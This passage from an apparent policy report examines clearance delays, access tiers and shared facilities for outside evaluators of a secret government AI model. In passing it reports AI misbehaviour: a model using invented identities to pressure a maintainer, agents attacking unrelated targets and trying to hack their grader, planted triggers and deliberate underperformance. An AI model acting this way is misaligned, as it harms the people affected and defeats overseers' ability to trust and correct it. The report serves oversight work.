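Several frontier models came out while she waited. By July, AISI's cybersecurity test included Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic published its safety report on Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and by the end of October OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 models and Meta's Muse Wonder were also out. She could not have tested any of these models in classified form before release.

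Her wait is about eight times as long as the 30-day window. If a developer had given the government access to a model on the day she was nominated, the window would have closed on 31 March, ten days into her investigation. To have her ready when a window opened, her sponsor would have to nominate her 243 days earlier, or 273 days before the planned release. At that point the developer might not have started training the model, let alone know that it would be good at attacking industrial controllers.

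The Performance Accountability Council wants cases at this level to take 75 days from start to finish. Even if the government met that target, clearing an evaluator would take two and a half times the length of the window.

A secret programme could allow more time to clear an evaluator, but if officials began using the model in the meantime, they would be relying on it before she had tested it.

A candidate with a simple history might finish well before October, because slow cases pull up the average. But the process could also take longer than the example suggests. The 243 days do not include admission to a compartment, and they may not include the time spent filling out the form, because the official measure traditionally began when the candidate submitted it. GAO found that this could omit up to 15 days. Officials planned to include that time from fiscal year 2026, but Jones found no source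 confirming that the new figures do.

### Faster investigations and a queue for decisions

Investigations have sped up. DCSA's fastest 90% of Top Secret cases took an average of 157 days in July–September 2025 and 67 days in April–June 2026. According to the Performance Accountability Council's quarterly progress report, *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR* (2026), DCSA's stock of unfinished cases had fallen by 56% since January 2025, to about 117,000. With fewer old cases waiting, investigators could start new ones sooner.

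Some of that progress may not last, because the stock began rising again in 2026. The council's two reports for April to June give different totals, 121,000 in one and more than 152,000 in the Performance Accountability Council supplement, but both show an increase. The supplement attributes the increase to more requests from the military and other agencies, and to more alerts about people who already have clearances.

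Finishing investigations faster also shifted delays to adjudication. DCSA told NISPPAC in March 2026 that a rush of completed investigations had left adjudicators with a backlog of 3,000 Top Secret cases and 9,000 Secret ones. The agency expected significant improvement by the next quarter, but in the later ClearanceJobs figures, adjudication still takes longer than investigation for contractors.

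This limits what faster background checks can achieve. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* that DCSA wants AI to make many small decisions and bring the results to a human. Even if AI eliminated the control-systems specialist's 97-day investigation, initiation and adjudication would still take 146 days, and she would get her clearance on 25 July. Halving the adjudication time would save 63 days, more than the 49 saved by halving the investigation.

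The government has started to automate adjudication too. A service called eVetting approves simple cases under fixed rules, and 39 of the 68 agencies meant to use it had adopted it by June 2026. The rules the council describes cover Secret-level cases and some jobs that involve no classified information, so they would not help someone who needs a Top Secret clearance. AI researchers with foreign relatives or employers might also fall outside any rule for simple cases.

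Wider automation depends on a new computer system that the Defense Department originally expected to complete in 2019 and now hopes to finish by the end of fiscal year 2027. According to GAO's testimony, the government postponed at least 46% of the milestones linked to the system between April 2025 and its January 2026 plan. A secret programme that needs evaluators next year should not rely on this automation to clear them in time.

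### Ways round the wait

The quickest option is to use someone who already has a clearance. When a person moves within the Defense Department to a post at the same level or lower, the new office can accept the earlier vetting. For years this took an average of one day, and in April to June 2026 it took two. At that speed, an engineer with a Top Secret clearance from another defence project could be ready on 3 March instead of 30 October, not counting any wait for access to a compartment.

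Moves between departments are harder to predict because the one- and two-day figures do not cover them. The intelligence agencies warn applicants that an existing clearance may not speed up the process. MeriTalk reports that GAO wants better data and a clear plan for the computer systems that agencies need to accept one another's decisions. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence is building a system to let intelligence agencies see the relevant records, which should help if the agencies trust them.

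Accepting existing clearances does not help experts who have never had one. A programme could set up a standing reserve of these experts from universities, companies and testing organisations, and clear them before it needed them. Contractors cannot collect clearances for possible future work, so the programme would have to give the reservists real classified tasks. For example, it could pay each of them to test every new version of the model for a few days, which would also keep them familiar with the programme's equipment.

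Continuous vetting would spare reservists a full reinvestigation every few years, but an automated alert can still delay them. Contractors told DCSA that an unresolved alert can stop someone moving to a new contract or special-access programme, and that they have no reliable timetable for resolving one. A reservist who changed jobs or took on a large debt might be unavailable when she was needed.

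Interim clearances are the main option for experts outside the reserve. The rules that Jones quotes allow a contractor's employee to receive temporary access for up to a year during the investigation, provided nobody has found anything that calls the person's eligibility into question. But an interim Top Secret clearance does not cover Restricted Data unless the holder also has a final Secret clearance, so it would be little use for testing a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons. Because admission to a compartment is a separate decision, an interim clearance also might not give an alignment researcher access to the training records.

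Nobody publishes how long interim clearances take. The closest available figure is for preliminary decisions that let people start work before their vetting is complete. In April to June 2026, these took an average of 24 days at the level that includes Top Secret. If an interim clearance took as long, the control-systems specialist would have received hers on 25 March, with six days of the 30-day window left. This is a rough guide, because a preliminary decision does not necessarily allow someone to see classified information, and only about half of agencies supplied data.

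The programme would also take a security risk by admitting people before it had finished checking them. The official 98% approval rate suggests that few would be unsuitable, but one spy could do a lot of damage in a programme that exists to keep secrets from a foreign intelligence service. Interim access makes more sense for someone who will question a model under supervision than for someone who will handle its weights.

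Giving AI evaluators priority would also help, but it would delay other applicants. In September 2026, CISA, one of the agencies responsible for the testing scheme, had about 250 prospective employees awaiting clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). A secret programme with strong White House backing could probably get its candidates cleared first. An independent body that wanted to check the programme might not have the same influence.

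New organisations can wait even longer for a secure place to work. Contractors at the March NISPPAC meeting said accrediting a secure facility takes 12 to 18 months. Even if METR had all its staff cleared, it could still be unable to test a secret model in its own office until the office was accredited.

### When nobody foresaw the speciality

A reserve works best for subjects the programme already knows it will need, such as hacking, biology and alignment. It helps much less with a surprising fault, such as Mythos 5's use of invented identities to pressure a software maintainer, which AISI discovered on 28 July 2026. If evaluators in a secret programme saw a model do this in a simulation, they might want advice from someone who studies how fraudsters win the trust of volunteers, but the reserve probably wouldn't include such a person.

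If a contractor nominated the fraud expert on the day of the discovery, the expert would, on average, be cleared on 28 March 2027, about four months after Anthropic introduced Mythos 5's successor in November 2026. Even if the process met the 75-day target, clearance would take until 11 October 2026, and the expert would still need admission to the relevant compartment.

The programme could look for a substitute among the roughly four million people who already have clearances. A military fraud investigator might know enough and be able to transfer within days. To find one quickly, the programme would need a searchable record of what cleared people know, including skills from earlier, unrelated jobs.

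It could also remove the classified details from the problem and ask an uncleared expert about the rest. The evaluators might describe the invented identities and their messages without saying that an AI model had produced them. The expert could reply the same week with other tricks to look for, and cleared staff could then test the model for those. But she could not question the model or see how it responded to her suggestions, so she would have little chance of finding a trick that neither she nor the staff had thought of.

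## Deciding what evaluators may see and touch

Cleared evaluators can find only the faults that their access lets them see. But the records that would reveal the most, like the training log in the water-treatment example, are often the ones the people running the programme most want to protect.

Two studies from 2026 set out the choices. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, start from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign the code agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code does not define the word. The researchers surveyed published evaluation reports, existing standards and research on downloadable models, consulted experts, and sorted access into three tiers:

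- **AL1:** evaluators can question the model and get basic information about it.
- **AL2:** they can also see some of the model's internal workings, retrain it on their own examples and read detailed accounts of the developer's tests.
- **AL3:** they can see all of its internal workings, along with comprehensive records of its training, testing and safeguards.

The other study, funded by Google, comes from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence research institute. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on three online workshops and individual consultations with 39 experts in all, some from frontier AI companies. They adopted the three tiers from Charnock and colleagues, then rated how much each type of access adds to risks such as theft, tampering and accidental exposure.

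Neither study tested whether deeper access helps evaluators find more faults or causes more leaks, so both rest mainly on informed judgement. The RUSI study also leaves out government evaluators. Google has an interest in how much outsiders can demand to see. The study's matrix has ratings for the dangers of granting access but not for the faults that evaluators miss when a developer refuses it. Even so, Hurel and colleagues argue against blanket restrictions, and their ratings don't obviously favour Google.

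### From questions to staff

For a secret programme, dividing access into five kinds is more useful than dividing it into three tiers, because managers may want to grant one kind and refuse another.

| Access | Faults that evaluators could find | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Dangerous abilities, jailbreaks, bad behaviour in realistic tasks | Ways past the safeguards; answers for training an imitation |
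| Models without safeguards | The most that the model could do for an attacker | Direct help with an attack; weaknesses in the filters |
| Internal activity and weights | Hidden abilities, planted triggers, deliberate underperformance | The model itself or details of its design |
| Training records | The cause of a fault, training aimed at passing tests, unreported bad results | Methods for building the next model |
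| Staff | Gaps in monitoring, ignored warnings, undocumented practices | Unwritten know-how; the names of people worth recruiting |

Evaluators who can only ask a model questions depend heavily on thinking of the right ones. Suppose someone has planted a trigger that makes a model reveal passwords when a prompt contains a particular eight-digit number. There are 100 million such numbers, so an evaluator who tried a different one in each of a million prompts would have a 1% chance of finding the trigger. Charnock and colleagues call this kind of testing unreliable for finding planted triggers, though it can expose many dangerous abilities.

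Hurel and colleagues rate questioning a model as one of the least risky types of access overall, but give it their highest risk rating for jailbreaks, because people find jailbreaks by asking questions. They rate the risk of theft by distillation as medium, though a few testers at isolated terminals would have little chance to attempt it.

Charnock and colleagues put the model's raw written reasoning in the lowest tier, AL1, while Hurel and colleagues put it in AL2. The difference matters because the reasoning can show whether a model failed at a task or chose not to do it. An agreement with evaluators should therefore list exactly what they will receive instead of promising a tier.

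Evaluators can answer that question more directly with models that have no safeguards, which developers often give CAISI. They can test the safeguards more thoroughly if they know how the filters work. OpenAI and Anthropic have given AISI and CAISI several versions of their filters, with details of the design and known weaknesses. A dishonest evaluator could ask a model without safeguards for help with a real attack, so the programme should record every session and have someone outside the evaluator's team review the records.

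The next kind of access covers the model's internal activity and weights. A modest form shows evaluators the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word. If a model gives a particular dangerous reply once in a thousand attempts, an evaluator would need about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it. With the probabilities, she could use a single run to calculate the chance of that exact reply, but she would have to know which reply to check.

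Deeper access lets evaluators look for internal signs of deception, or retrain the model slightly to bring out hidden abilities. Charnock and colleagues found that full internal access had proved most useful on downloadable models, but that no outside evaluator had yet piloted it on a closed one. Their survey dates from January 2026 and relied on public information, so developers may have allowed more access since then or without disclosing it.

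The danger depends partly on whether evaluators can take anything away. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, an example that Hurel and colleagues cite. A programme can avoid this kind of leak by keeping the weights on its own server and sending evaluators only the results of the measurements they request. Results that include word probabilities can still reveal details of a model's design.

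Permission to change the model is the riskiest type of access in the RUSI study. It gets the top rating for four of the eight risks in the matrix, including tampering and weaponisation. But evaluators could retrain a separate copy of the model that officials use, and the programme would destroy that copy afterwards. This would remove most of the danger of tampering, though someone could still steal the altered copy.

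Training records reveal how engineers built a model. Someone who learned those methods could use them to build the model's successors, whereas someone who stole the weights would get only one model, which would soon be out of date. Hurel and colleagues therefore rate access to training data as a high risk for "capability reconstruction", their term for copying a model by learning how its developer made it. Evaluators would also learn from these records how much material about pathogens the model was trained on, which behaviour engineers had rewarded and whether they had left bad test results out of their report.

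Evaluators can learn things from staff that they cannot learn from the model or the files. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether monitoring covers every place where the company uses it and how people respond to a warning. Apollo tests models for deception and wants to do this kind of work inside AI companies, so it has an interest in the argument. Still, it is hard to see how an evaluator could discover an ignored warning just by questioning the model. The risk of giving evaluators access to staff is that those who work for several developers could carry unwritten know-how from one to another. In a secret programme, they would also learn who held the most important knowledge, which a foreign intelligence service would want to know.

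One kind of access usually cannot make up for the lack of another. Charnock and colleagues point out that planted triggers would remain very hard to find by questioning the model, even if evaluators had the full training data. Deeper access takes longer to use. The EU code treats 20 working days as enough for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues would allow more for AL3. AISI and Apollo had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 30-day window under Executive Order 14409 contains 20 to 22 working days, so it barely meets the code's standard, and only if evaluators receive everything on the first day.

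### The advantage of a small group

A secret programme could give a few people much deeper access than any member of the public gets to a commercial model. A company that opens its training records to an outside evaluator has to worry that the evaluator will soon work for a competitor. The programme could vet its evaluators, keep their notes in a sealed building and have any who disclosed secrets prosecuted. With training records, internal measurements and permission to question engineers, these evaluators might need only an afternoon to explain a puzzling refusal that thousands of outsiders could argue about for months.

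The programme could give evaluators different levels of access. Most testers could get the model with and without its safeguards, because they contribute mainly by trying many different tasks. A much smaller group could examine the model's internal activity and training records and question the staff. If a tester found something strange, that group could look for the cause. Testers from several organisations could share one secure site. The arrangement would limit how much any tester could give away, but it would work only if the smaller group had time to follow up the testers' reports.

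### Evaluators who work inside the company

The embedded evaluator is the nearest existing model for this smaller group. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that every frontier AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. In November 2026, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* made embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation on frontier AI.

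Working inside the company lets evaluators start before the model is finished. Apollo Research argues that tests of the final version could not have caught problems like the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. In that incident, a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them.

Anthropic has started giving independent evaluators access to information that the public does not see. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported in October that six METR evaluators had moved into the company's offices and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety-relevant information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company shows it to evaluators and has them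 publish their conclusions.

METR has since published results that would have been hard to obtain from outside the company it studied. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to a letter from White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, METR found that the company's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. People outside Anthropic could measure some of the improvement by testing its released models, but they would struggle to establish the cause without internal records.

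METR, which had seen a private version of Anthropic's risk report and extensive internal data, also reached a more worrying conclusion than the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

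Two weeks earlier, METR staff had reviewed another part of the risk report with much less information. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report. The reviewers could judge whether its argument made sense, but were poorly placed to notice what it left out. The two reviews covered different subjects, so comparing them does not show how much the extra access changed METR's judgement.

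METR reports that even with the deeper access, much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it. Outsiders cannot easily help resolve this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. When a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White declined to provide the missing material and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". So even a private company that has invited evaluators in and lets them publish keeps much of what they see secret.

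Embedded evaluation is too new to have settled rules. In September, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture and said that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, including METR and Apollo. But Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that these assessors have less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

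"Employee-like access" could also mean very little in a secret programme. An engineer who works on training data in a compartmented programme may never see how officials use the model, and an evaluator with the same access would not see it either. The programme could follow the wording of Amodei's principle and still keep evaluators from putting the evidence together. Its rules would have to name the compartments that evaluators may enter and protect evaluators from losing access for reporting something unwelcome.

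### A fault split between compartments

A government could use a secret model to check software before officials install it on government networks. The programme could keep its data, training and deployment in three separate compartments and assign one evaluator to each.

The training data consists of 40,000 past reviews in which a person approved or rejected a piece of software. In 600 of them, a contractor approved every program stamped "supplier audited" without reading the code. The evaluator in the data compartment notices these reviews but records them as a minor flaw, because they make up only 1.5% of the total and she has no reason to think the model will ever see the stamp again.

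In the training compartment, engineers reward the model for making the same decisions as the human reviewers. The model matches 97% of the decisions in reviews held back for testing. It does even better on stamped programs, because the contractor approved all of them and the model has learned to do the same. The evaluator in this compartment sees an excellent score, which the fault has slightly raised.

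The office that uses the model receives 10,000 programs a month, 7,000 of them from approved suppliers. The office's software automatically labels those 7,000 "supplier audited", and the model approves nearly all of them without checking them. The evaluator in the deployment compartment sees only the high approval rate, which seems reasonable for approved suppliers. A spy who broke into one supplier's systems could get malicious code onto government networks without the model flagging it.

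Each evaluator did a competent job. But anyone who had seen both the contractor's reviews and the automatic stamp would have become suspicious, even without knowing about the training. They could have confirmed the fault in minutes by stamping malicious code and asking the model to check it. An evaluator in the training compartment could have run the same test, but only if she had happened to think of that phrase.

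If the programme had sold the model commercially, suppliers and customers might have found the fault by accident. Someone would eventually have submitted the same program with and without the stamp and got different answers, although an attacker might have noticed first.

Faults that involve more than one compartment become harder to find as the number of compartments grows. Three compartments form three pairs, but ten form 45. If each evaluator had access to only two of the ten, the programme would need 45 evaluators to examine every pair, and they would still miss any fault that required knowledge of three. A single evaluator with access to all ten could in principle find any of these faults, but a foreign intelligence service that recruited her would learn about the whole programme.

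A sensible compromise would be to give two or three people access to every compartment, watch them closely, and let the other evaluators ask them questions. The deployment evaluator could ask whether the stamp appeared in the training data and get a yes or no without reading the data herself.

Software could do some of this work too. Charnock and colleagues suggest letting evaluators run controlled searches of a developer's training data. A program with access to two compartments could routinely search the training data for every phrase that the deployment software adds. In the invented case, it would report that "supplier audited" appeared 600 times and that approval followed every time. This would reveal very little about the rest of the data. But someone would have to design each search in advance, so the program could still miss an unfamiliar kind of fault.

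To stop evaluators from learning how to rebuild a commercial model, Hurel and colleagues recommend security controls including need-to-know approval and a compartmented system. Those controls make sense for a visiting tester with a narrow task. But if a secret programme applied them to every evaluator, nobody outside its senior management could see how the parts fitted together.

Evaluators sometimes also restrict information among their own staff. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This reassures developers, but a colleague who has seen a fault in another company's model might never learn that the unreleased model shares it. A secret programme that hires an evaluator with such rules should agree with it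 at the start which researchers may share findings with each other.

### What the Skipjack panel could examine

In 1993 the US government invited five outside cryptographers to study Skipjack, a classified cipher, and publish a verdict on it. The NSA had created Skipjack for the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let officials with legal authority listen in. The government invited the outsiders because cryptographers usually trust a cipher only after many people have tried and failed to break it, which was impossible while Skipjack remained secret.

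In its interim report, published in July 1993, the panel approved Skipjack and found no significant risk that anyone would find a shortcut for breaking it. The panel also estimated how long the algorithm would resist an attacker who tried every key. Skipjack's keys were 80 bits long and those of DES, then the standard cipher, were 56 bits, so Skipjack had 2^24 times as many possible keys. If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, it would take 24 halvings, or 36 years, before breaking Skipjack cost as little as breaking DES did in 1993.

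In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a weakness elsewhere in the system without having the secret design. He had a prototype encryption card that used Skipjack with the same arrangement for official access, known as key escrow, and he could send it data and see how it responded.

The escrow system attached to each encrypted communication a 128-bit field from which officials could recover the key. The receiving device would decrypt the communication only if the field passed a 16-bit checksum. As Blaze explained in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), a random field would pass about once in 65,536 attempts. Each attempt took the encryption card about 38 milliseconds, so a user trying to evade escrow could expect to find a false field that passed in about 42 minutes. That was too slow for most telephone calls but quick enough for email or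 stored files. The user would still have the full protection of Skipjack encryption, but officials could not recover the key from the false field.

Blaze had not broken Skipjack, so his discovery did not contradict the panel. The government declassified the cipher in 1998, and within a year outside cryptographers found a theoretical attack on a version with 31 of its 32 rounds of scrambling. The attack did not work on the full cipher, so the panel's verdict held up under public examination, although the margin of safety was thin.

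The panel had much deeper access than Blaze, but its published verdict covered only the algorithm. The panel wrote that security depended on the whole system and promised a later report on the rest. Blaze had the equivalent of question-and-answer access, but to a working device that included the escrow system. A reader who took the panel's approval of Skipjack as approval of the Clipper scheme would have been badly misled about whether the scheme could do what the government wanted.

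A panel that approves a secret AI model could create the same false confidence if its review excludes the filters, the tools the model can use, or the permissions officials give the model. Something similar has already happened with a commercial model. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards before launch, and that its own outside red-teaming had confirmed the fix. But AISI could not run the tests it needed to verify the final configuration, so it could not tell the public whether the version on sale was safe, however good its earlier work was.

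A secret programme should therefore let evaluators test the complete system exactly as officials will use it, and test it again whenever someone changes the filters, tools or permissions. Like Blaze, they could do much of this testing by sending requests and watching what happens. This reveals far less than the weights or training records would, so the programme would have little security reason to refuse.

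## Running a national laboratory as a shared testing facility

A secret programme could let outsiders test its complete system by copying the Energy Department's user facilities, where scientists from other institutions apply for time on equipment that few universities could afford. The department's Office of Science supports 27 of them, including X-ray sources, particle accelerators and supercomputers. Nearly 39,000 people use them each year, according to the office's *FY 2026 Office of Science Budget in Brief*.

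A facility begins by publishing a call for proposals. On 11 August 2025, NERSC, a supercomputing centre in Berkeley, California, opened its main call for computer time starting in January 2026, and closed it eight weeks later. Reviewers then score the proposals, and the facility gives time to the best ones until none is left. The Advanced Light Source, an X-ray source also in Berkeley, granted 27% of the time that scientists requested on one instrument between January and July 2026, and 94% on another. It publishes the cutoff score for each instrument, so rejected applicants can see how close they came.

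Facility staff help successful applicants plan and run their experiments. Users who intend to publish generally pay nothing to use the facility, while a company that wants to keep its results private pays the full cost. An AI facility could use the same terms. Academics would test the model for free in return for publishing what they could, and a government office that wanted to keep its results private would pay for its tests.

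### Weapons work and open science on one laser

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California is a useful precedent because weapons scientists and astrophysicists share it. It belongs to the NNSA, the nuclear-weapons agency, so it is not one of the 27. Its 192 laser beams heat and compress small targets to conditions like those inside stars and nuclear explosions.

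In October 2025 the National Ignition Facility exposed samples of weapons-grade plutonium to a burst of neutrons from a fusion reaction. The results help scientists judge whether the W87-1 warhead would survive an enemy's nuclear defences (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026). Brunton (2026), in *National Ignition Facility Update*, lists eight open-science projects for 2026 on the same machine, including studies of white dwarf stars and the matter around black holes. A researcher at Imperial College London leads one of them.

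Four programmes share the laser's time: fusion, weapons science, other national security work and open science, which the laboratory calls Discovery Science. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Time Allocation and Experiment Scheduling* describes how the user office gives each programme blocks of time over six months. The programmes fill their blocks with experiments, one committee combines these into a schedule, and a second committee approves it.

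Open science gets a small share of the facility's time. Its nominal allocation is 18 shots (firings of the laser) a year, with 16 planned for fiscal year 2027 (Gatu Johnson, 2026, *NIF User Group Meeting and Discussion*). A shot takes 7.75 to 15.25 hours, depending on its type, and the facility has 120 hours a week for shots (Fratanduono, 2026, *What's New for Users at the NIF*). Eighteen shots would therefore take between 140 and 275 hours, or one to two and a half weeks of the facility's year. Open science had 44 shots in fiscal year 2015, when Herrmann (2015) put its share of the facility's time at about 8%.

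The open-science users also miss out on the most powerful experiments. Gatu Johnson, who chairs the user group's executive committee, thinks they are highly unlikely to get their own ignition shots, in which fusion releases more energy than the laser delivers, in the next few years. She advises them to look for ways to add their measurements to other programmes' shots. An AI facility could easily end up giving officials the newest model and outside researchers last year's. To prevent this, the programme would need to reserve a fixed share of time for outside researchers on every model in use, before anyone was competing for it.

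NIF protects its secrets mainly by changing which computers collect the data. Before a classified experiment, staff convert the facility and move control of the instruments to a classified network. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Classified Operations* describes this switch as routine for several instruments, though a few cannot take classified data. The experiments can involve Restricted Data, such as weapons designs, up to the Secret level. But the target's appearance must not reveal anything classified, because the facility cannot handle images of targets that would reveal secrets. The facility also keeps two schedules, one open to all users and a more detailed one behind a password on the laboratory's own network.

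Sharing the machine takes a lot of staff time. The standard reviews begin about six months before a shot, and new lead researchers must show experts that they understand their training. Users praised the liaison scientists who help them, but told Gatu Johnson's committee that they still had trouble getting the right information when they needed it. They had also asked for a better way to obtain spectroscopy data after shots, and the facility trained three more people to handle the transfers. An AI facility would need to give its users similar help, particularly if they included psychologists and lawyers who had never worked on a closed network.

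### Confidential records in a locked room

NIF lets outsiders use a machine that is also used for secret work, but it does not show them the secret data. At the federal statistical research data centers, outside researchers can study confidential records that the government may not publish, such as individual companies' payrolls or people's answers to the census. The Census Bureau runs more than 30 of these secure sites with universities and other partners.

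An economist studying whether a tax cut led small companies to hire more must first submit a proposal. The agencies that hold the records she needs decide whether the project is feasible, lawful and useful to them. She must then pass a background check and swear an oath to protect the data for life. Breaking it can bring up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. A foreign citizen can usually qualify after living in the United States for three of the past five years.

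The economist works at a terminal in the centre, while the records stay on the government's servers. She can't take any results home until a reviewer has checked them. For example, a table showing the total steel payroll in a county with only one steelworks would reveal that company's payroll, so the reviewer might tell her to combine several counties. She can then publish the table and draw whatever conclusions she likes from it.

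This system shows that a government can let outsiders study secrets without deciding what they may conclude. It also requires no security clearances, because the records are confidential but not classified. If officials classified everything about an AI model as Top Secret, its testers would face the average eight-month wait for contractor clearances. If officials instead accepted that the model's ordinary answers were not state secrets, a programme could classify the weights and training methods but put most of those answers in a lower category, with legal penalties for disclosure. Many more people could then use the facility.

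### An AI facility in five steps

A psychologist and a software engineer might suspect that a secret model criticizes a bad plan less harshly when told that a senior official wrote it. An AI facility could handle their project as follows.

1. **Proposal.** The facility publishes a call twice a year, listing the kinds of access on offer without describing the model's abilities. The researchers try their experiment on a commercial model and send in the results with an unclassified proposal. Academics without clearances can therefore help to review it. Livermore's scientists already do something similar with a smaller laser, the Jupiter Laser Facility. Ideas that work there often move on to NIF, according to Evangelista (2026), in *NIF and JLF User Groups Celebrate Milestones and New Capabilities*.
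2. **Vetting.** The facility starts background checks on both researchers as soon as reviewers approve the project. Since they want only to question the model, they need less vetting than someone who will examine its weights.
3. **Work on a closed network.** A liaison engineer loads 400 flawed plans onto a server with no outside connection. The model reviews 200 that name a junior analyst as the author and 200 that name a cabinet secretary. It approves 30 of the first group and 80 of the second. The researchers can follow up any odd answers while they are still at the terminal.
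4. **Output check.** A reviewer who did not work on the project reads what the researchers want to take out. The approval rates, 15% and 40%, reveal little about how to build the model. The reviewer holds back two of the model's answers because they describe a weakness in a real government network, and gives the researchers a written reason within ten working days.
5. **Publication.** The researchers publish the rates, the method and the plans, which they invented themselves. They call the system "Model C". Other people can repeat the experiment on commercial models and criticise the design, but only another approved user can check the result on Model C.

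Officials would learn something from the project that they could not learn from a hacking benchmark. People outside the programme would also have a published number to argue about, which they wouldn't get from a red team that reported only to its managers.

### How many researchers it could take

A site with 40 terminals, open 48 weeks a year, would have 1,920 terminal-weeks. If each project brought two researchers for six weeks, it would use 12 terminal-weeks, so the site could take 160 projects and 320 researchers a year.

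Each project might send out ten batches of results, with six hours of checking for each batch. For 160 projects, that makes 9,600 hours of checking a year, or the work of six people at 1,600 hours each. If a liaison engineer can look after ten projects a year, the site also needs 16 liaison engineers.

| | One site | Ten sites | 32 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects a year | 160 | 1,600 | 5,120 |
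| Researchers a year | 320 | 3,200 | 10,240 |
| Equivalent in full-time researchers | 40 | 400 | 1,280 |
| Output reviewers | 6 | 60 | 192 |
| Liaison engineers | 16 | 160 | 512 |

In an essay for the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo calls for at least ten thousand outside researchers. Admitting them all would take 32 sites with 40 terminals each. The statistical agencies have about that many centres, though one with 40 terminals would be large. Ten sites would be enough to match the effort of ten thousand people who each spent about an hour and a half a week on the model. But Kokotajlo wants researchers to have access to every model still in use inside the company. Someone who visited a site for six weeks would see only the versions available then, and might be back at their university when engineers installed a worse one.

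Computing power would probably not be the main limit. In a separate call for AI projects, NERSC initially offers each accepted team up to 10,000 hours on a node with four graphics chips. If all 160 projects at a site used that much in a year, they would need 6.4 million chip-hours, or about 730 chips running continuously. A frontier model would need newer chips than these, but a government able to train such a model could spare a few hundred.

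Finding the people would be harder. The middle estimate is that about 480 citizens are able, willing and free to do this work. If every user needed a Top Secret clearance, one and a half sites would occupy all 480. Short visits and the right to publish should attract people who would never join the programme, and lighter vetting would let in some foreign researchers. Without at least one of these changes, there would be little point in building a third site.

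The output reviewers would come from much the same pool, because they need to understand AI and hold clearances. The estimate of six hours a batch assumes most results are tables. If researchers wanted to take out long conversations with the model and each batch took 20 hours, one site would need 20 reviewers, and 32 sites would need 640.

### Where the comparison with a laser fails

The operators of a beam line, the channel that carries X-rays from their source to an experiment, publish its specifications so that scientists can decide whether to apply to use it. The National Ignition Facility can switch to a classified network for one experiment and back for the next. But operators cannot remove an AI model's secret abilities whenever an outsider uses it, so any answer might contain something that the programme wants to protect.

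A chemist might ask the model an innocent question about catalysts and receive a description of an unpublished reaction. The answer might be harmless in itself but reveal the programme's progress to a rival government. The reaction might also be a step towards making a nerve agent. The reviewer of this answer has to know chemistry, whereas a reviewer of census tables can apply fixed rules about how many companies must contribute to each figure.

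The facility could make the checks easier by agreeing with researchers in advance on the form of their results. The two researchers in the example might say in their proposal that they would publish nothing from the model except two approval rates. A reviewer could then release the rates in a day. But the most valuable results are often unplanned, and these would go through the slowest review.

Foreign users are another difficulty, because the existing facilities depend on them. ExecutiveGov's *DOE INCITE Program Opens 2026 Call for Proposals for Advanced Computing Access* notes that the programme, which awards time on some of the department's largest supercomputers, welcomes applications from around the world. The February 2026 meeting of Livermore's laser users drew people from institutions in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Canada. An AI facility might admit citizens of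 close allies under an agreement between governments, but it would almost certainly turn away Chinese citizens, including many who already work at American universities.

An open call would also reveal that the model exists. Even if the calls left out the details, a rival who read them all could work out roughly when a new model had arrived. The facility could hide some of this by running commercial models on the same network and giving all of them code letters. Users would not know whether Model C belonged to the government or to Google unless its answers revealed it. They would also be less likely to judge it by its maker's reputation. But no such arrangement is possible if the government wants to deny that it has a programme.

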